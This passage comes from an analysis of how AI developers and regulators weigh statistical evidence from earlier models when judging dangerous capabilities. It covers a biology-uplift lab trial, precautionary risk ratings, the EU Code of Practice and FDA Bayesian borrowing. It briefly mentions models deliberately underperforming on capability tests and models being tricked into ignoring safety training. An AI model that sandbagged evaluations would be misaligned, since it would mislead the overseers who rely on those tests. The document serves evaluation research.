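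Neither margin would have covered the jump from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos Preview, which was at least thirtyfold. A margin wide enough for a thirtyfold rise would put the alert at eight minutes, and nearly every recent model would set it off. Barnett and Thiergart say that no existing method can predict the size of the gap between an early sign and the dangerous ability, or show that there is a gap at all, so the two might appear together.

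### Counting the same evidence twice

An evaluator can include a forecast of growth in either the margin or the prior, but a careless evaluator will count it twice by including it in both.

Suppose the threshold is four hours, the last model managed tasks of an hour and a half, and the evaluator expects its successor to manage tasks twice as long. Putting the growth in the prior gives a forecast of three hours, which is below the threshold. Putting it in the margin gives an alert threshold of two hours, and the old model's hour and a half is below that, so the conclusion is the same. But comparing the three-hour forecast with the two-hour alert threshold would make the successor appear well over the limit, only because this counts the doubling twice.

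An evaluator can use a forecast in both the prior and the margin if the two uses cover different periods. The prior can allow for growth from the old model to the new one, and the margin for growth between the new model's test and the next test. The evaluator should therefore record which months each adjustment covers.

Counting earlier evidence twice is more dangerous when that evidence is reassuring. If a predecessor had no successes in 20 trials, one evaluator might give that record full weight in the prior, which reduces the clean trials the new model needs from 28 to 8. Another might leave the record out of the prior but raise the cut-off for the probability of danger from 5% to 20% because the danger now seems remote, which reduces the number to 15. An evaluator who does both would pass the new model without testing it, because the predecessor's record alone puts the probability of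 danger at 11%, below the 20% cut-off.

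## One laboratory trial analysed in two ways

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 attempting five biological tasks without a teacher. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the newest language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The tasks resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but involved a virus that doesn't cause disease. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used the models.

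The paper reports two analyses that seem to disagree. The researchers had chosen completion of all three core tasks as the primary outcome in advance. Of the participants with access to language models, 5.2% completed all three, compared with 6.6% of those without, and the one-sided p-value for a benefit was 0.76. After seeing how few people had succeeded, the researchers also fitted a Bayesian model to the results of all five tasks. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the Bayesian model is right, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The paper reports an 85.5% probability of some gain, and a log-normal curve fitted to the interval gives almost the same figure.

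| Outcome | With models | Internet only | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.76 |
| Pipetting (preliminary task) | 82% | 78% | 0.33 |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.75 |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 0.19 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 0.29 |

The last four rows were the secondary outcomes. Cell culture came closest to significance, and participants with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Whether the difference in success rates is significant depends on small choices in the analysis. Hong and colleagues had registered a z-test, which would have given a p-value of about 0.042. Before learning who was in which group, they switched to Fisher's exact test because successes were too rare for a z-test to be reliable. That was a good reason for the primary outcome,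 but a weaker one for cell culture, where 95 people succeeded. Counting only the 128 participants who attended nearly every session gives a p-value of 0.025. None of these results would be significant after a Bonferroni correction for four tests, but the researchers made no correction because they regarded each task as a separate skill.

### More data or a different method?

The use of Bayesian inference does not by itself explain why the Bayesian analysis found a benefit and the significance test did not. A Bayesian analysis of the primary outcome alone would not show a benefit either. There were four successes with models and five without, and with a uniform prior on each group's success rate, the probability that models helped is only about 37%.

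A conventional test of all five tasks also gives a much more favourable result than the primary analysis. Participants with models completed 150 of a possible 385 tasks, and the others completed 129 of 380. Comparing the groups within each task and adding up the differences gives a p-value of about 0.04 if each person's results on different tasks are independent. They probably aren't, since someone who is good at one task tends to be good at the rest. With a correlation of 0.2 between tasks, the p-value is about 0.09. Most of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from which results the researchers counted, rather than from how they defined probability.

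The priors contributed little to it. Hong and colleagues describe them as weakly informative, chosen to keep the estimates within a reasonable range, so they contain almost no information from earlier trials.

The primary outcome was uninformative because so few participants succeeded. When planning the trial, the researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core tasks, and calculated that 75 people in each group would give 90% power. Only five people in the internet group succeeded, so the group with models would have needed 13 successes for a significant result, about 2.6 times the internet group's success rate. The researchers estimate that the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling.

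Using all the tasks reduces this problem, but it assumes that help with one task is evidence of help with another. For the core sequence, the raw success rate with AI models was 0.79 times the rate without them. The Bayesian model estimated a ratio of 1.32 (with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35) and a 78% probability of some gain. Its estimate was in the opposite direction because it also used evidence from the other tasks.

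Molecular cloning is a reason to be wary of this. Participants with AI models did slightly worse at it, and Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong answers about the planning it required. The models may really have helped less with cloning than with cell culture. The researchers compared four statistical models and chose the one that best predicted results left out of the fitting, but it did barely better than one that estimated each task separately. All four gave similar overall estimates, so the choice affects the conclusions about individual tasks more than the average.

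Partial progress gives better evidence of some benefit. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of those steps, the share of people who got that far was larger in the group with models than in the group without. The probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. As with the simulated network attack, counting only complete successes discarded much of the evidence.

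### When would a gain be dangerous?

An 85% probability of some gain includes gains too small to matter. The log-normal approximation gives rough probabilities for larger ones:

| Success rate multiplied by at least | Typical task | Core sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any gain) | 85% | 78% |
| 1.5 | 41% | 30% |
| 2 | 13% | 7% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 5 | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |

The smallest figures depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, but a fivefold gain is clearly implausible for these participants and models. Vaccaro and colleagues give fivefold as an example of the smallest effect that might matter for safety. The trial was large enough to detect a gain of that size. If models had raised the success rate on the core sequence from 6.6% to 33%, the trial would have had about a 99% chance of a significant result.

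Suppose an evaluator's null hypothesis is that models multiply success on the core sequence by at least five. The conventional 95% confidence interval, from 0.24 to 2.62, excludes this, and the Bayesian analysis leads to the same conclusion. If the evaluator instead considers a doubling dangerous, neither method rules one out at the 5% level, since the conventional p-value against a doubling is about 0.065 and the Bayesian probability of a doubling is about 7%. An evaluator who thinks a miss is 19 times worse than a false alarm would therefore add safeguards if a doubling is dangerous, but not if the danger begins at a fivefold increase. In this trial, the choice between a danger threshold of two and one of five affects the conclusion more than the choice of statistical method.

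There is some evidence about what a fivefold gain would mean outside the laboratory, though it consists of people's judgements. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without. Their median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. (They defined "large" as at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.)

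The trial can't show how far a determined attacker would get. Participants received the equipment and materials and never had to combine the tasks into one project, which made their work easier than an attacker's. But they had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image for help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

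### Earlier trials as a prior

An informative prior could have changed the interpretation of the primary outcome far more than the uniform prior did. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 people, some with a record of accurate forecasts and others with expertise in biosecurity or virology. Their median predictions were that 12% of trial participants would complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them, a ratio of 2.25. If an evaluator had used a prior centred on that ratio, with a 95% range from 1 to 5, the probability of some gain after the primary result would still have been about 92%, and the probability of a doubling about 27%.

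The forecasts behind that prior were far too high, though the prior would have looked reasonable. Virologists missed by the most, predicting 30% and 40%. Most people's view of the wider danger didn't change much when they learned the results. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it.

A prior could also be based on results from earlier trials, which might seem safer than using forecasts. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a trial for Claude Opus 4 in which people drafted plans for acquiring bioweapons. According to a table by Vaccaro and colleagues, people with Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as those without a model, a significant difference. The ratios for the weaker Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7 were 1.7 and 1.5, and neither was significant.

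The table lists the sample size as not provided, so nobody can work out from it how much weight the result deserves. Suppose it was only just significant, with a 95% interval from 1 to about 6.3. Combining it with the estimate for a typical laboratory task gives:

| Weight on the Opus 4 trial | Estimated ratio | Probability of some gain | Probability of at least a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 85% | 13% |
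| Half | 1.6 | 94% | 19% |
| Full | 1.7 | 97% | 26% |

Giving the Opus 4 result even half weight is hard to justify. Opus 4 was one of the models available in the laboratory trial, but the earlier result measured the quality of a written plan, while the trial measured whether people could do the work. A better plan may raise someone's score a good deal without raising their chance of success in the laboratory.

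The results for Sonnet 3.7 also suggest that the ratio depends heavily on the trial. Anthropic's system card for that model reported a ratio of 2.1 for acquisition plans, but the model's ratio in the Opus 4 trial was 1.5 for apparently the same kind of task. In a later Anthropic trial, on reconstructing a virus, the ratios were 1.3 for Sonnet 3.7, 1.8 for Opus 4 and 2.0 for Opus 4.5. An evaluator can learn something about successive models by comparing their ratios within one trial, but ratios from different trials may differ for reasons unrelated to the models.

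Other trials differ even more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, and those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Anthropic's trial for Claude Mythos Preview involved 33 biologists with doctoral-level training. Those with the model scored 0.64 on a planning task, and the control group scored 0.37. The closest match to the laboratory trial is a pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), who divided ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no bench experience into two groups.

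| Trial | Participants | Work | Ratio with and without models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory | 1.4 per typical task |
| Los Alamos pilot | 10 novices | Laboratory | Not significant |
| Anthropic, Opus 4 | Number not provided | Written plans | 2.5 |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 33 biologists | Written plans | 1.7 |
| Zhang, Knight and colleagues | Novices | Computer-based problems | 4.2 |

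Only the two laboratory trials are similar enough to pool without a long justification, and adding ten people would hardly change the result. Each of the two Anthropic trials could be used as evidence in analysing the other if their participants and scoring were comparable. Pooling the novices who worked at a computer with those in the laboratory would be a mistake. If the true ratios were equal, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 4.2 and 1.4 less than one time in a hundred. Giving both trials full weight would yield a combined estimate of 2.8, which is above the upper limit of the laboratory trial's interval. Two older studies of written answers, by the research organisation RAND and by OpenAI, found ratios of 0.94 and 1.15, so an evaluator who could choose which trials to include could get almost any prior.

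### Newer models

The laboratory result applies to models from mid-2025, and searches found no laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. There is now a specific reason to expect a different result with these newer models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the conversations and notebooks from the molecular cloning task. The original coding suggested that 56 people with access to models had got past the planning stage, and 12 of them (21%) completed the task. The notebooks showed that only 29 had a workable plan, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%. Those 29 may also have been more able than the others, which would make the hands-on work look easier than it was.

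Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. This weakens the case for using the trial as reassuring evidence about a new model, though better advice won't necessarily make novices succeed. Forecasters surveyed after the trial expected only a small change. Their median prediction was that 7% of people with access to models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat.

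Vaccaro and colleagues propose a cheaper way to keep up with new models, using a regression to predict a model's effect on people from its benchmark scores. Evaluators would fit the regression to earlier human trials and run a new trial when the prediction passed a set limit. Few comparable trials exist, so the regression would be based on little data, and the gap between computer and laboratory results is a reason to distrust its predictions for practical work.

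Luca Righetti, a senior author on the laboratory trial, argues in a post for METR (2026) that researchers should repeat such trials about every six months and run benchmark tests on each model released in between. The first trial cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out during its eight weeks, so a trial for every release is unrealistic. Regular repeats with the same tasks would give evaluators results they could reasonably pool, especially for the internet-only group. However, detecting a doubling of a 6.6% base rate with 80% power would take about 250 people in each group.

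## How developers and regulators treat evidence from earlier models

Developers can't run an eight-week laboratory trial before every release, so they rely on what they learned from earlier models. They use earlier results to treat a new model more or less strictly, or to replace a new test, but mostly without a formal statistical rule. In its comparison of company policies, METR notes that xAI and Magic heavily emphasize quantitative benchmarks, while most of the other companies don't.

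### Precautionary ratings

OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, sets a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which a model reaches if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could use a computer terminal and outside applications. OpenAI acknowledged in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model met this threshold, but treated it as High anyway and activated the corresponding safeguards. According to Fortune (2025), these included refusing suspicious requests and flagging potentially unsafe ones for expert review. OpenAI's Boaz Barak, quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, said ChatGPT agent was the first model the company had classed as High for biological risk.

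If OpenAI had kept the null hypothesis of safety, it would have waited for evidence strong enough to reject that hypothesis. Instead it acted on a suspicion. A rule that weighs misses against false alarms supports this whenever the probability of danger is above a cut-off, which is 5% if a miss is 19 times worse than a false alarm. "No definitive evidence" could describe a probability of 6% or 60%, so outsiders can't tell from the phrase how cautious the decision was.

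OpenAI repeated the decision for its next major model. Its *GPT-5* system card treats the reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, as High "similarly to ChatGPT agent", again without definitive evidence. This makes sense if the new model is at least as capable in biology as the old one, because any danger in the old model would then carry over. The earlier judgement therefore leads to stricter treatment of the new model. A new test at the same threshold could change the safeguards only if a good result justified removing them, since a bad result would call for safeguards that are already running.

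A developer can rate two models in a row as dangerous out of caution, without having found that either one is. Suppose OpenAI had put the probability that ChatGPT agent met the threshold at 30%, and GPT-5 had inherited the rating without any new evidence. An analyst who later counted both as dangerous models would set the prior for the next model far too high. To prevent this, a developer can report the test result separately from the reason for the rating.

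OpenAI took a similar precaution in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. That August, it said it "cannot rule out" that the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the next cyber threshold. It rated the model Critical in September.

"We cannot rule it out" and "we have no definitive evidence" can describe the same data, though the first sounds more worrying. In the 29-trial test, any result from one to six successes fits both. A model with a true success rate of 2% would produce such a result 44% of the time, and one with a rate of 20% would do so 64% of the time. A developer's judgement may also rest on evidence other than trial counts, which is another reason to report the counts.

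### Comparison instead of a full test

Evidence from earlier models can also let a developer skip its most demanding tests. The developer usually compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model it has already evaluated, a method the Frontier Model Forum calls a "relative capability assessment".

A developer can use the comparison to clear a new model in two ways. The developer can show that the model is less capable than one already judged safe without safeguards. Or the developer can show that it is about as capable as one that specific safeguards made safe, and then apply similar safeguards to it. The second argument also depends on how well the safeguards work on the new model. If the new model is easier to trick into ignoring its safety training, it won't be as safe, even with the same benchmark scores.

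According to the Forum, these comparisons are usually enough for models behind the frontier. A model that scores somewhat higher than its predecessor may also not need a full assessment if both are far from the threshold. Near the threshold, even a small gain may matter, and developers tend to test more. Many developers also set triggers for fuller testing that apply even when the threshold seems distant, in case the benchmarks missed a jump in capabilities.

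Anthropic used to have a rule of this kind. It required a full assessment only for a model notably more capable than the last one, and otherwise used the earlier result in place of a new test. In February 2026 the company rewrote its policy around reports on the risks of its models and published roadmaps for its safety work. In its card for Claude Opus 5.5, released that September, Anthropic treats one biological threshold as reached and the next as not reached. Earlier results can support the first conclusion much better than the second, because a successor is usually more capable.

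Google DeepMind compares new Gemini models with earlier ones and also sets alert thresholds. The comparison can lead to stricter testing by showing how quickly the models are approaching a capability threshold.

These comparisons depend on whether the benchmarks track the dangerous ability. The Forum recommends benchmarks that correlate with broader capabilities, still distinguish between the best models, and give stable results when the evaluator rewords the questions. Developers should prompt both models in the same way, check whether test answers appeared in the training data, and find out whether a low score reflects inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance. A new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, may need its own assessment even if the model scores lower than its predecessor on everything else.

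Some developers are trying to apply test results from one version of a model to later versions of the same model. They run the expensive tests on a snapshot taken during training, then use automated measures to check that later training hasn't changed the model too much. The Forum says these techniques aren't reliable yet, so developers make conservative assumptions about how capabilities might change after the snapshot. Applying results from one generation of models to the next needs much stronger support, since they can't always be applied even between snapshots of the same model.

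The Forum, like Righetti, suggests running human trials periodically instead of for every release. Developers would use them to measure the risk from current AI in general, then apply the result to representative models. Earlier evidence would then replace a new trial for most releases, although it could soon go out of date, as with the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models.

### Europe's rule on similar models

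The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the most detailed official rule for using evidence from an earlier model. Companies sign the Code voluntarily to help show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act, although following it isn't conclusive proof that they do. According to the Commission, the safety chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

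A signatory has to fully assess a model before putting it on the market. The signatory must identify the severe risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, and add protections if they aren't. It doesn't have to repeat parts of that model's earlier assessments that are still appropriate. This exemption applies across versions of the same model, so a developer that gives an existing model new tools could keep some old results and redo only the tests that the tools affect.

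A different model can also qualify for lighter treatment if it is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The conditions are in the Code's second appendix, which the online collection *AI Act Documents* reproduces. They apply to each risk separately, so a new model might qualify for lighter treatment of biological weapons risk but not of cyberattack risk.

The reference model must either have gone through the full process with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the safety chapter was published in July 2025. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and protections. The Code assumes the developer knows enough about its own models, and about any other model for which it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. Finally, the developer must have no other reasonable grounds to think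 the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the harm to occur.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on any of the relevant lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk. The developer may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
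- No known difference in abilities, tendencies or protections could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think it is.

A developer that meets these conditions doesn't have to have independent outside evaluators test the model before release, give outside evaluators free access to it afterwards, or publish a summary of its report on the model. It still has to justify the comparison in the report it sends to the EU's AI Office. Using earlier evidence therefore reduces outside scrutiny more than it reduces the developer's own work. This is strange, because the exemption depends on the developer's own claim that the models are similar.

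The condition on scores can be very strict or very lenient, depending on how a developer handles chance variation. Suppose two equally capable models take ten independent benchmarks. If the new model's observed score had to be no higher on every one, it would have about a one in a thousand chance of qualifying. The margin of error avoids this problem, but a developer could set it too wide, for example by treating any increase that is not statistically significant as no increase. On a benchmark with 200 questions, a one-sided test at the 5% level detects a rise in the true score from 60% to 65% only 27% of the time.

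The safer approach is to assume the new model is materially better unless the data rule this out. If both models really score 60%, the developer needs about 1,190 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that the rise is less than five points. This figure treats the two sets of answers as independent, and using the same questions for both models usually reduces it. The model must also pass every benchmark. With ten independent benchmarks and an 80% chance of passing each, an identical model would pass all of them only 11% of the time. The Code calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to cover measurement error and missing information about the reference model. This fits the safer approach better, but the Code doesn't prescribe a test.

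Disregarding minor gains could let capability drift upwards if each new model became the reference for the next. The Code limits this by requiring the reference model to have completed the full process. A model that skipped part of that process because it was similar to another model presumably can't be the next reference, though the appendix doesn't address such chains directly.

If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. A model could therefore stay on the market for half a year without the outside testing it should have had, unless other evidence of danger forced the developer to act sooner. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter principle for audits, under which each finding would state its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important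 one no longer held. A finding about a successor could list the reference model's status as one of those assumptions.

### Where the Code makes earlier evidence count against a model

In other parts of the Code, earlier evidence makes an assessment more rigorous. When developers look for possible risks, they must consider what is known about similar models, including serious incidents and near misses. Their evaluators must also receive past test results where appropriate.

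The safety margin has to account for weak elicitation, possible gains in capability after the assessment, and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer should therefore keep a record of how wrong its previous assessments were. Suppose that after each of its last four releases, users found better ways of prompting the model, and the success rate on a hazardous task was up to three times the rate measured before release. To stay within the 10% threshold after another threefold increase, the next model would need a measured rate of at most 3.3%. Showing this at the 5% level takes 89 trials without a success, instead of the 29 needed for a 10% rate. Four releases are too few to establish that the rate will never more than triple, but they are a good reason to allow for some increase.

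Developers must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their models have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. This forecast is close to a prior for the next model. Suppose a developer gave its next release a 70% chance of crossing a threshold, and used a test that passes 5% of models that have crossed it (the significance level) and 80% of those that haven't (the power). If the model passed, there would still be about a 13% chance that it had crossed the threshold. The Code doesn't tell developers to combine the forecast with the test result, but an AI Office official who had both could do the calculation and ask why the company considered 13% acceptable.

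The Code leaves the choice of statistics largely to developers. It requires rigorous evaluations, and its glossary lists large enough samples, statistical significance and statistical power among the ways to demonstrate rigour. But it sets no significance level, required power, prior or correction for multiple tests, and doesn't specify whether the null hypothesis should be that the model is safe or that it is dangerous. A developer could therefore choose safety as the null hypothesis, which favours release, report a p-value and still comply with this part of the Code.

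Reporting standards leave similar choices to developers. In their checklist, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. They also ask which findings would have changed the conclusion and whether the developer registered these beforehand. They don't ask for a significance level or a prior. UK AISI's software for pooling evaluation results is a research tool and doesn't impose a standard on developers.

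Even without a standard level, these details would make an old result much easier to reuse. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory protocols that OpenAI changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions for its o3 model, to make it harder and more realistic. The change probably improved the test, but old and new scores can't be compared directly. Developers following the checklist would also predict how near-future models will perform. After several releases, outsiders could compare those predictions with the results and learn how much to trust the developer's next forecast.

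### The standard for borrowing in drug trials

American drug regulators have specified in much more detail when earlier data can count. The FDA's nonbinding draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), starts from the usual rule for conventional trials, which limits the chance of any false claim of effectiveness to 2.5% across all the main outcomes. At that level, the 29-trial test would need 36 trials.

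A company using Bayesian methods can sometimes adjust its criterion for success to keep the same 2.5% limit. The FDA considers this suitable when the company wants to use a complicated adaptive design, or when it has no relevant earlier information and uses a prior that reflects this. When the prior contains data from earlier trials, the limit may not be appropriate. If the FDA agrees, the company can base its claim on the posterior probability that the drug works. It can also set the criterion by weighing the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one.

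The company must show that any earlier data it borrows are reliable and relevant. Relevance depends on how similar the patients, treatments and outcomes were, how recent the data are, and whether medical care has changed since. The company must choose its sources by rules fixed in advance and look for unfavourable as well as favourable evidence. The FDA normally expects data on individual patients so that it can examine differences between the trials. An AI developer that borrowed only an earlier model's published score would provide very little by comparison.

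The FDA gives the example of Rebyota, a gut-microbe treatment that prevents a bowel infection from returning. The main trial formally included data from an earlier trial of the same product, and the FDA approved the treatment in 2022. For two diabetes drugs, supporting analyses used results from adults to help assess the effect in children. The FDA's reviewers accepted this because the disease works similarly in both groups, even though it progresses differently.

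In these cases, the earlier data concerned the same drug, whereas an updated AI model is more like a new drug from the same family. In the FDA's example involving closely related drugs, however, earlier results count against the new drug. If several have failed, it is natural to doubt the next one and use a sceptical prior. The agency says such priors haven't been standard practice. Still, counting earlier bad results against a new model suits AI well, since a predecessor's dangerous ability is more likely to carry over than its safety.

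Even relevant data usually need discounting. The FDA warns that if a company gave adult results full weight, they might satisfy the criterion for children before any children were tested. Likewise, in the running example, suppose a predecessor had no successes in 28 trials. If the evaluator started from a uniform prior and gave that record full weight, the successor would meet a 5% limit on the probability of danger before it was tested. The FDA recommends reporting how many patients the prior is equivalent to, which would reveal the problem.

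Companies that borrow data must also examine what happens if the prior is wrong. They simulate trials under different assumptions, including pessimistic ones, and calculate how often a claim of success would be correct. They have to include the case where the drug has no effect. For an AI model, the equivalent is a successor exactly at the danger threshold.

The table shows a similar check for the predecessor with no successes in 20 trials. It gives the share of passing successors that would be dangerous under two pessimistic assumptions about what the developer had built. Both assume that the safe successors have a true success rate of 1%.

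| Weight on the 0-in-20 record | Clean trials needed | If 30% of successors have a 15% rate | If 50% of successors have a 10% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 8 | 11% | 32% |
| Half | 18 | 2.7% | 15% |
| None | 28 | 0.6% | 6.5% |

Giving the predecessor's evidence full weight fails to meet a 5% limit under both assumptions. Giving it half weight meets the limit under the first assumption but not the second, where even ignoring the predecessor isn't quite enough. The FDA's approach can't establish which assumption is right, but it requires the company to show how much its conclusion depends on the assumption. The European Code doesn't require an AI developer to do this calculation when it compares a new model with an old one.

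The FDA also suggests that companies may benefit from choosing their method of borrowing before they know the results of the trials they will borrow from. An AI developer could similarly decide, before testing its current model, how much the results will count as evidence about the next one, and give that rule to a regulator or outside evaluator.
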